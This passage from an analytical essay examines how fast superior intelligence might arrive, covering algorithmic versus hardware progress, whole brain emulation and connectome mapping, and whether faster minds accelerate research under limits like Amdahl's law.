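They then compared how different designs improve with size. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. The *Transformer*, which replaced them, processes many tokens together. In the experiments, a Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amount of computation in typical notable models of 2023, they got these gains:

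| Change | Saving in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in factors of ten, and their savings appear only with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the extrapolation requires the trend to hold over another factor of 100,000 or more. The exact figure of 352 is therefore not very reliable, but the gap does widen in the measurements themselves.

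Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models to training computation. Between their earliest and latest periods, the computation used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared by all developers were worth a factor of 7.5. These results support the hardware-first view less than they seem to, because the 80 to 90 per cent is the share of hardware and data together. The study calculated each model's computation as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so training the same model on ten times as much text counts as ten times the computation.

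Data quality also matters. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that paired public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data collections from the same years. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data had cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these would give a factor of 44, but the article's combined yearly rate of 1.57 compounds to only about 15 over six years.

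According to the article, work on model designs still mattered, because many improvements stopped large training runs from breaking down and so made it possible to use more computing power. An experiment that measures savings at small scale can't detect this. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point about image recognition, where the computation needed to match a leading 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. That figure leaves out all the earlier work that first made it possible for a system to do the task.

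Epoch AI's survey found estimates of software progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which counts better data as software progress, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold.

The error that most distorts this subject is to credit hardware alone for gains that came from hardware, data and ideas together. Ho and colleagues mention a study of mixed-integer programming, a method for planning and scheduling problems. Over about twenty years, software became 50 times faster and hardware 20 times faster, so the combination became 1,000 times faster. Another twentyfold gain in hardware alone would make it only 20 times faster, not another 1,000 times. People can also give algorithms too much credit, since much of the "algorithmic" progress behind the figure of 22,000 depended on larger computers.

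### Hardware first, intelligence soon after?

Bostrom was right about the method. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, one of the two approaches he named, and their developers built them without a theory of thought. Chislenko was also right that people would need better designs than those of 1998 and that slow humans would have to find them.

The timing is harder to judge, because no particular date marks the arrival of "adequate hardware". In 2012, when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the Japanese K computer could perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which is ten brain-equivalents at the middle estimate. No superior intelligence followed within a few years. But nobody used the K computer to search for one, the Transformer wasn't invented until 2017, and training a mind takes much more computation than running it. If adequate hardware means enough to train a superior intelligence,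 nobody yet knows how much that is, so we can't use the record to refute Bostrom's guess.

The record shows that the three inputs grew together on ordinary chips. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In his view, scaling is no longer enough, and he expects another age of research from 2026.

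An assembler would break this pattern by increasing one input suddenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of what could go wrong:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *A* and *T* start out equal and both grow a millionfold, *C* grows by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. If only *T* grows a millionfold, *C* grows by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup>, which is still a large gain but only half as many factors of ten.

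A comparison with the past gives a similar result. Suppose that developers in 2023 had nanocomputers with 14,000 times the computing power for the same electricity, but only the LSTMs and methods of 2012. If the old methods needed 3,360 times as much computation, the nanocomputers would have more than made up the difference. But the disadvantage of LSTMs grows with scale, so at 14,000 times the computation it might have cancelled most or all of the gain. On these rough figures, the hardware jump would have been worth about as much as eleven years of ideas, and it would not have replaced later ideas.

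Those ideas might come faster, however. Gundlach and colleagues point out that improvements that matter only at large scale are hard to recognise on small computers. With abundant computing power, researchers could test every old proposal at full size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that people may have developed algorithms suited to large computers because computing power was growing. If so, the assembler would lead to new algorithms after a delay. Nobody has measured that delay, but Bostrom's "few years" would be a reasonable guess.

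Judged by the past rate of growth, the laboratory with the assembler would gain a limited speed-up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 14,000-fold increase is just under seven years of growth, and the laboratory would get it as soon as it had enough working nanocomputers to replace a data centre like Colossus 2. To keep model size and training data in the balance given by scaling laws, it would also need about 118 times as much data. No source supports a figure for how long it would then take to train a superior intelligence.

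## Turning computing power into superior intelligence by copying brains

A laboratory that could copy a brain would need neither more training data nor a better training method, because the copy would include what the brain had already learned. This is why uploading appealed to Drexler and Bostrom. Whether it avoids the software problem depends on how much people have to know about a brain before they can copy it.

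### How much a copier has to understand

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish understanding why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from knowing what its parts are, how they connect and how each responds to signals. Like Drexler, they think that copying a brain mostly requires the second kind of knowledge, which is knowledge of detail. But they accept that some functional understanding is unavoidable, because researchers have to decide which data matter and notice when a simulation goes wrong.

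Copying a brain also requires *scale separation*, meaning that above some level of detail, simple rules can stand in for everything that happens below it. Computers have this property, so a program that imitates an old computer can track its bits and ignore the currents in its wires. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies change large ones. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, uploading may be impossible in practice.

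Nobody knows where the cut-off lies in a brain, or whether there is one. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, and in an informal poll most workshop participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first uploads might need level 8 or 9. The last column below converts the roadmap's figures into amounts of Drexler's rod logic, at 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second per gram.

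| Level | What the model adds | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Rod logic for one brain at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Connections, and when each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.1 mg |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 g |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 kg |
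| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10 kg |
| 9 | States of protein complexes and their places in the cell | 1 billion | 10<sup>30</sup> | 100 tonnes |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> tonnes |

These numbers are much larger than Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> because an upload has to reproduce the way a brain works, while his estimate allows any method that can do the same tasks. On his estimate, the gram of nanocomputers matches ten million brains. It would run 10,000 uploads at level 4, one at level 5 and a thousandth of one at level 6.

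### Preserving and scanning

Existing methods of scanning at this resolution destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the preservation methods of 2008 were probably not good enough for a whole human brain. Molecular machines might later scan a preserved brain in more detail, but they could not recover details lost to poor preservation. Robert Freitas suggested avoiding preservation by having medical nanorobots take the measurements inside a living brain.

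The roadmap estimates how long a scan would take with improved versions of ordinary equipment:

1. A thousand slicing machines, each ten times as fast as the best prototype of the time, cut up the brain in 3.5 years.
2. At 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres per *voxel* (a three-dimensional pixel), the slices contain 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> voxels. Perhaps only a tenth of them need imaging at full resolution.
3. A thousand microscopes, each with a thousand beams, record a million voxels per beam per second.
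4. Dividing 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> voxels by 10<sup>12</sup> a second gives about 3.5 years of imaging.

An assembler that could make a thousand times as many slicers and microscopes would shorten each job to little more than a day, provided that technicians could divide the brain into enough blocks without losing track of fibres at the cuts.

Merkle proposed a more ambitious method in 1994. As the roadmap describes it, molecular machines would take a brain apart atom by atom over three years, in 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cubes 0.4 micrometres wide. (That many cubes would fill only about a sixth of a human brain, so each machine would have to work through several.) Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no detailed design for such a disassembler. It would have to work in the cold, recognise whatever molecule came next and break bonds without letting the remaining atoms rearrange themselves. They thought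 it would probably be significantly more complex than an assembler, so a laboratory might have a working assembler but no working disassembler.

### From pictures to wiring

A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. In 2008, tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. At that rate, tracing a cubic millimetre, which contains a billion cubic micrometres, would take at least half a million working years.

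Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes, which they call proofreading. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cost of each reconstructed neuron at about $16,500 for the first connectome, that of a worm, and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Progress by September 2025 was as follows:

| Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
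|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten datasets from individual animals |
| Adult fruit fly brain | About 140,000, with some 50 million synapses | Complete and proofread for a female (2024); a male brain and nerve cord followed in 2025 |
| Larval zebrafish brain | About 100,000 | Imaging complete; proofreading under way |
| 1 mm³ of mouse visual cortex (the MICrONS project, 2025) | About 120,000, with 523 million synapses | Software has traced it; people are proofreading a small fraction |
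| 1 mm³ of human temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells identified | People have fully proofread 104 neurons |

A human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of the mouse sample. Simple multiplication gives this:

| | 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 120,000 | 144 billion |
| Synapses | 523 million | 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Images, at 10 nm and 2 bytes per voxel | 2 petabytes | 2.4 million petabytes |
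| Cost at $100 per neuron | $12 million | $14 trillion |

The neuron count is higher than the 100 billion the roadmap assumes, but it is close enough to show that volume is a fair guide to the amount of data. The cost of $100 per neuron is more doubtful. It is probably too low for current methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. Mapping 100 billion neurons for a billion dollars would require cutting the cost to one cent per neuron, a 10,000-fold reduction. The fall from $16,500 to $100 was 165-fold and took about four decades.

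There are signs that it will keep falling. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new software has cut the main error rates at least tenfold, and that compression can shrink the images by up to 128 times, which would leave about 19,000 petabytes for a human brain. On a small scale, researchers have also given each neuron a molecular barcode, which lets software match the severed pieces of one cell. Nanocomputers would speed up the tracing, and an assembler could make the storage hardware. Scanning and tracing are the stages that benefit most from having more equipment.

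### Why the worm's diagram was not enough

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986 after fifteen years of work. The diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Any laptop can simulate a network that small, so if the wiring diagram were enough to copy the worm's brain, somebody should have had a working digital worm long ago.

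Models of the worm C. elegans still reproduce only a few of its behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drive the body without receiving sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 neurons, includes this feedback and follows a chemical gradient in realistic zigzags.

The original diagram did not give the strength of each synapse or the electrical behaviour of each cell, both of which a simulation needs, and researchers still have direct recordings for only a few kinds of cell. OpenWorm fills the gaps with values from other species. BAAIWorm's builders checked five representative neurons against recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. This was sensible, but it means the model's success can't show that wiring alone is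 enough.

Worm neurons also influence cells to which they have no direct connection. Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what one would expect from the wiring diagram, because cells also release chemicals outside their synapses. Other researchers have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and their receptors, but no simulation includes them.

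Finally, the 1986 diagram combines parts of five worms. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms, so the diagram may not match any single worm.

After completing a scan of a human brain, researchers would still have to turn it into a working mind. Sandberg and Bostrom count a complete scan, and even a database of all the parts in it, only as milestones. The first result they count as a real success is a model that produces typical brain activity, such as sleep or waking. Next come models that learn and behave as the species does, and then models that behave like one particular individual.

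The worm is an imperfect guide to human brains, however. Many of its neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage, whereas human neurons fire in spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on signals outside the synapses. Efforts to emulate it have also had few researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Structure, activity and chemistry

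Researchers who expect a brain's structure to reveal much about how it works can cite studies of fruit flies and young zebrafish. Whole-brain models based on the fruit fly's connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. In young zebrafish, a model constrained by the wiring accurately predicted the activity of a circuit that controls the eyes.

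They also argue that dead tissue is more practical to study. It keeps still, so microscopists can take as long as they like, whereas recording from a living brain requires keeping the animal alive and getting signals out through the tissue. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or around 1 per cent of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. If nobody can work out how neurons behave from dead tissue, uploading a human may be impossible with foreseeable instruments.

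However, feeding and grooming are fairly fixed behaviours, and a model that predicts them might still fail to learn or to keep a memory. Electron microscopes reveal little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Even recordings of activity may not show which model is right, because many different models can fit the same recording. To choose between them, experimenters have to switch particular cells on or off and see what changes. Zanichelli and colleagues call the inference from structure to function an unsolved problem.

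They propose to measure everything in small animals, learn how function depends on structure and molecules, and apply the result to mammals. *Expansion microscopy* could help, because it swells the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope and preserves labels attached to particular proteins. A good deal of a brain's chemistry survives death and can be part of the scan, so the dispute narrows to whether neurons that look alike and carry the same proteins also behave alike. If they do, researchers can measure each type once; otherwise, they may have to test the living neurons of the brain they want to copy.

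Molecular machines could matter more to copying brains than to any other part of the dispute. They might identify every protein in place, or record from inside a living brain and so avoid the limits of present instruments. But a list of molecules does not contain the rules by which a synapse strengthens or a cell changes its firing. People would have to find those rules by experiment, and some of the experiments can't be hurried, because long-term changes in synapses take minutes to hours however fast the computer analysing them.

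### Running the copy and checking it

Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes. Nanocomputers would remove this limit at levels 4 and 5.

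A working upload would also need a body and surroundings, real or simulated. People deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within a few days, and an upload presumably would too. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an upload with a generic spinal cord might spend months of subjective time almost paralysed while it learned to move. At a thousand times normal speed, three subjective months would take about two hours of real time.

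It is harder to check that the copy is right. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A faithful upload would remember the event or know that it had forgotten. The roadmap recommends starting with animals, by training one, scanning it and testing whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. When a test fails, fast hardware lets researchers try many corrections, but they may have to study living brains again to find out which one is right.

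### When the first upload would run fast

Whether there is a hardware overhang depends on which stage is finished last. If computing power comes last, Sandberg and Bostrom expect simulations of increasingly complex animals, with plenty of warning before a human one. If better interpretation of scans or better models of neurons come last, the computers may already be more than adequate, and a breakthrough could take research quite suddenly from simple brains to human ones. If the only problem is that the scanners are slow, more money can speed up the work.

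*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a November 2008 exchange in which the economist James Miller argued that the first upload would probably be slow. Its makers would be remembered in history even if they lost money, so somebody would try as soon as it was barely affordable. With $300 million, a group could rent perhaps $3 billion worth of off-peak hardware for a thousand hours, and its upload might need ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one. Miller's argument works only if hardware is the last requirement to be met.

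Hanson also expected the first upload to be expensive. He thought dozens of groups would try when an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost under a billion dollars, and that most would fail. After one succeeded, its engineers would find savings of several orders of magnitude fairly easily, then struggle to find more. He expected the economy as a whole to grow much faster, but doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

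Carl Shulman thought that one project might. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, he argued, the project can copy its best engineers as often as its hardware allows. He described the result with a simple model:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the research done so far, in researcher-years, and *h* is the amount of hardware. The efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and it rises as research accumulates. If *e* = *ks* for some constant *k*, total research doubles every (ln 2)/(*hk*) years, so ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. Shulman concluded that a government could start explosive improvement in the software by handing over its server farms, which could run "many millions of copies" at normal speed.

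Hanson replied that a profitable product brings wealth, and that wealthy rivals can pay for research too. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money. Shulman answered that only the leader could turn money into cheap emulated engineers. This exchange is mostly about who would win. Shulman's assumption about the cost of an upload matters more to how soon a superior intelligence would appear, and present prices give a rough test of it.

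| Level | Running cost per year, present chips | Running cost per year, rod logic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $11 million | $40 |
| 5 | $110 billion | $400,000 |
| 6 | $110 trillion | $400 million |

The table scales up the earlier estimates of a brain-equivalent's yearly cost, $11,000 and 4 cents, and again leaves out design and cooling. On present chips, even a level-4 upload would cost far more than an engineer. The world's AI chips in January 2026 had enough processing power to run about 15,000 of these uploads at normal speed, but enough memory for only about 150. Shulman's millions of copies would require either the savings that Hanson expected or better hardware. With nanocomputers, there would be an enormous overhang at level 4, very little at level 5 and none at level 6.

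A faster upload would need even more hardware and power. At level 5, an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would need a kilogram of rod logic and 600 megawatts. One running a million times faster, as in Bostrom's 24-hour scenario, would need a tonne and 600 gigawatts, about a sixth of the world's average electricity output. Signal delay would also limit the machine to about 30 centimetres, even if signals travelled at the speed of light, but a tonne of rod logic would make a cube about 85 centimetres wide.

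An assembler would make an overhang more likely, because it would supply computers and scanning equipment before anyone had finished the models of cells and synapses. But if level 4 is enough and those models were ready on day 0, Colossus 2 could already run a human upload. The laboratory would then need the assembler only to run uploads faster, to run more of them, and perhaps to scan the brain.

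The scan is the only part of the laboratory work for which the sources support a time estimate. Scanning a brain would take about three years with Merkle's disassemblers, if they worked, or around 3.5 to 7 years with the roadmap's thousand slicers and thousand microscopes, depending on whether imaging could begin before the slicing was finished. More machines might shorten the roadmap's scan to days. No source supports an estimate of how long it would take to learn how the scanned cells and synapses behave, so the total time from nanocomputers to a working upload can't be estimated from these sources.

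## Whether faster minds make faster progress

The same argument applies to every route to superior intelligence: the first such mind will think faster than people do, so research will speed up and soon produce something far better.

Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans can to bring an equally radical change. In 1998, he still relied mostly on this analogy when he predicted a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

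The analogy is good evidence that people save time when they can test a model instead of the real thing. But the model has to be accurate, and running it faster doesn't make it so. People make models accurate by checking them against the world. An engineer can simulate a bridge, for example, because somebody has measured the strength of steel.

### How infinitely many doublings fit into a few years

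The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already put numbers on a runaway of this kind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while only humans work on it. Machines as able as human computer scientists then join in. Once they double the size of the research community, he reasoned, the cost should halve every two years. His equations are

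d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the whole community, with the human one counted as 1, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and *A* is (ln 2)/4. More researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers buy more researchers. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

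A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity at a definite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys the equal of the whole human community (*R* = 1), Solomonoff puts that date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the spending it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (An exact solution gives dates about 0.1 years earlier, which makes no practical difference.)

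He thought the middle case reasonable. He estimated that by 2025, 10,000 machines with the computing power of a brain would cost $100 million, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. He expected at least hundredfold growth in those 11 years rather than a literal infinity, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying. Even hundredfold growth would require the cost of computing to halve every 15 days by the time *c* reaches 100, so chip factories would have to change over to a new generation of hardware twice a month.

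In 1996 Yudkowsky published a simpler version in which the researchers become faster instead of more numerous. Suppose that researchers who think at human speed need 18 months to double the speed of computers. If they run on those computers themselves, they can do the next 18 months of work in nine months, and the next in four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into three years because each takes half as long by the clock as the one before. This requires each doubling to take the same amount of subjective time, but later ones might take more as the easy discoveries run out. It also requires every part of the work to speed up as much as the minds do. To see how much this second condition matters, suppose that 15 of the 18 months are spent thinking and the other three waiting for a factory to make the chips.

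| Doubling | Time it takes if everything speeds up | Time it takes with a fixed three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 9 months | 10.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.1 months | 3.9 months |
| Tenth | 1 day | 3 months |
| Total for ten | 3 years | 5 years |
| Total for twenty | 3 years | 7.5 years |

The wait keeps computer speed from becoming infinite, because no doubling can take less than three months. But growth would still be very fast. Computers would eventually double in speed six times as often as before, and a thousandfold gain would take two and a half years. So it is easy to show that speed won't become infinite, but we learn little from this about how fast progress could be.

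### Waiting for the experiment

The transhumanist philosopher Max More, who also commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, doubted that fast thinking would achieve so much. He wrote that a very fast human mind would still need to cooperate with slower ones, carry out experiments and wait for the results, and that its imagination would be no wider than before. He borrowed Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog, which he said still couldn't play chess or solve differential equations. He thought a few fast minds would make little difference to the world, but millions working together would improve it impressively fast. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

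The dog is a weak argument against faster research, though, because an upload of an able engineer can already do engineering.

Vinge, replying to another commentator, thought superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the slower humans they left behind. That would require them to be able to do every part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, only some of which AI can do. In this model, a surplus of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Better technology helps by getting more research out of each unit of computing power and by shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. A mind that merely runs faster helps in the first way, but those tasks still take humans just as long.

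*Amdahl's law*, a rule that computer designers use, tells us how much a slow part of this kind matters. Let *f* be the share of the original time that stays the same, and let everything else become *m* times as fast. Then the whole process becomes *S* times as fast, where

*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*)

If researchers on a 100-day project spend 90 days thinking and ten waiting for experiments, a mind a million times as fast would do the thinking in about eight seconds. The project would still take ten days, so it would finish only ten times as fast.

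| Share of time that stays the same | Mind 10 times as fast | Mind 1,000 times as fast | Mind 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If faster thinking can't shorten 10 per cent of the time that research takes, a mind sped up a millionfold makes hardly more progress than one sped up a thousandfold. So for most research it may not matter much whether signal delays in rod logic limit an upload to a thousand times human speed.

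An upload that thinks a million times faster would do a year's research in half a minute only if the whole process sped up as much as its mind. That happens only in the last row of the table.

Which row applies depends on the field. Mathematics probably comes closest to the last row, because it needs no laboratory and a program can check a formal proof. But some mathematics relies on long computations, and a fast mind would have to wait for those too.

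Programmers have to wait for their programs to run. One researcher, in an online comment on Yudkowsky's work, guessed that he spent about a week of an average month waiting for his code, and that people accounted for the rest. If he is right, *f* is about a quarter for his work, and even an infinitely fast mind would only quadruple the pace.

In the chip example, the factory takes three of the 18 months, so *f* is a sixth and faster minds could speed up the project at most sixfold. The limit would be lower for a design that needs several production runs, each depending on the last. It is lower still in biology, because faster thinking doesn't make cells divide or animals age any faster. A study of a drug's effects on people over ten years would still take ten years. If such waiting takes up half of a project's time, faster minds can at most double the project's speed.

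Yudkowsky argued that if a laboratory closes at night so its researchers can sleep, its progress must depend more on the speed of their brains than on the speed of its instruments. The researcher with the slow code replied that his group's computers ran all night. Yudkowsky may well be right that brains are the slowest part of most laboratories now, but if they sped up enough, the instruments would become the slowest part.

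Bostrom's answer was to speed up the laboratory as well. If uploads control a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, the waiting shrinks by some factor *l*, and *f*/*l* replaces *f* in the formula. If 10 per cent of the time is spent waiting and the laboratory becomes a hundred times as fast, the limit on the speedup rises from ten to a thousand. If Drexler's small apparatus could build and test a new circuit in five minutes instead of three months, that step would be about 26,000 times as fast.

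This is an advantage of the nanotechnology route over the others, and More allowed for it when he said that physical changes would take time unless full nanotechnology and robotics came first. But Drexler's times are calculations, and a molecular laboratory helps only where the process under study is itself fast, so it would not shorten the wait for a mouse to grow old.

### One jump in output, or faster growth

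Hanson objected to the speed argument on economic grounds. He argued that if minds calculated faster, some kinds of production would become cheaper, which would cause a one-time jump in world output but would not make it grow faster afterwards.

Suppose thinking accounts for 20 per cent of the cost of everything and suddenly becomes free. The same resources then produce 25 per cent more. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would have gained that much anyway in about seven and a half years. After the jump, growth returns to 3 per cent.

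Hanson is right about minds that do accounts or write contracts. But faster minds that do research make more discoveries every year for as long as they stay fast, so growth does speed up, unless discoveries become harder to make at the same time. If these minds discover how to make faster computers to run on, the first jump leads to a second. The objection therefore depends on what the fast minds do and how much of that work speeds up.

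Hanson also thought the historical record counted against the view that progress speeds up with the processors behind it. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress sped up enormously while human brains stayed at the same speed. Over the last century, computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress increased little.

Early history shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, but faster brains might still speed it up. The record of the last century seems to be stronger evidence against the idea that faster minds make faster progress, but Amdahl's law could explain it. Computers sped up the calculations while people kept thinking at their usual speed, so human thought became the slow part.

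In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky asked how much slower the chipmaker Intel would develop its next generation of computers if its engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had sealed boxes containing computers from 2018. He said he couldn't answer because he didn't work there, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect the engineers with old computers to fall back to the 1998 rate of adding transistors. If he was right, the engineers contribute a great deal that their computers don't, and the record of faster computers is a poor guide to what faster engineers would do. A chipmaker could roughly test the first case by giving a team old machines for a few months.

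Finney, another member of the mailing list, told Hanson that computers had so far had too little power to make a difference. He thought that once they had far more total computing power than humanity, and problem-solving methods as good as ours, they might solve problems correspondingly faster. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at the rate of the time, even an economy dominated by computers might double only every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

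Finney also predicted that new ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson said that this had always been true, and that the rate at which people absorb change had long limited growth. That is a good reason to expect the wider economy to lag, but it applies less to the route to superintelligence, because a laboratory can use its own discoveries without waiting for others to adopt them.

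### A million copies or one fast mind

A million copies of a mind at normal speed do as much thinking in a year as one mind running a million times faster, but the two suit different kinds of work. In a long proof where each step depends on the last, the copies mostly wait for one another, so the fast mind finishes sooner. In More's view, people could match a single fast AI by sharing out research, but that is true only of work they can divide.

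When a problem requires experiments, many copies of a mind can have the advantage over one fast mind. Suppose it needs a hundred independent experiments and each takes a month. A hundred copies with a hundred laboratories would finish in a month, while one fast mind with one laboratory would need more than eight years and sit idle for most of that time. The copies would need all hundred laboratories, and an assembler would be very useful for making them. If each experiment depends on the one before, the work takes more than eight years either way.

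Copies also have to coordinate. Economic models of research often allow for this by raising total effort to a power *λ* of at most 1. If *λ* were 0.5, a million times the effort would produce discoveries only a thousand times as fast.

Solomonoff's model treats machine researchers as separate people, but in an afterthought he wrote that it is better to have "two experts in the same head than two in the same room". Speech carries little information, and people have poor access to what others know but can't put into words, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything. Multiplying the machine's capacity by *n* should therefore multiply its scientific output by a factor much larger than *n*. He concluded that a machine equal to the whole computer science community might need to be only a third to a tenth of the size he had assumed, or probably smaller.

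Yudkowsky also thought that people don't think well together in large groups. *New report*, his announcement of a long 2013 study of these questions, mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. One game is weak evidence, and a vote is a crude way to combine opinions. A well-organised team might have done much better. Copies of one mind would start with the same knowledge, but also with the same blind spots.

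### Thinking more or computing more

Applying Amdahl's law here assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. A mind with subjective years to spare between experiments would presumably plan them more carefully and run fewer. In AI research, an experiment usually means training a model, so the question is whether more thought can make up for a shortage of chips. Some people expect better ideas, more careful selection of experiments and small trial runs to save a lot of computing power. Others reply that every idea eventually needs a large and expensive test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the second group some support, because the biggest improvements it measured show their full value only in large models.

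Economists describe such trade-offs with an *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. It is the percentage by which firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer one sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine computing power for research, *K*, and researchers' labour, *L*, in a standard formula for research effort:

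*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The constant *γ* sets the weight of computing power. When *σ* is one half, the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law, with *γ* in place of *f*. The table shows the effect of a millionfold increase in labour when computing power stays the same, using equal weights for illustration.

| *σ* | Increase in research effort |
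|---|---|
| Close to 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | About 320,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this dispute with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over those years, while researchers became more expensive. If the laboratories responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are substitutes. Measured this way, *σ* is 2.58.

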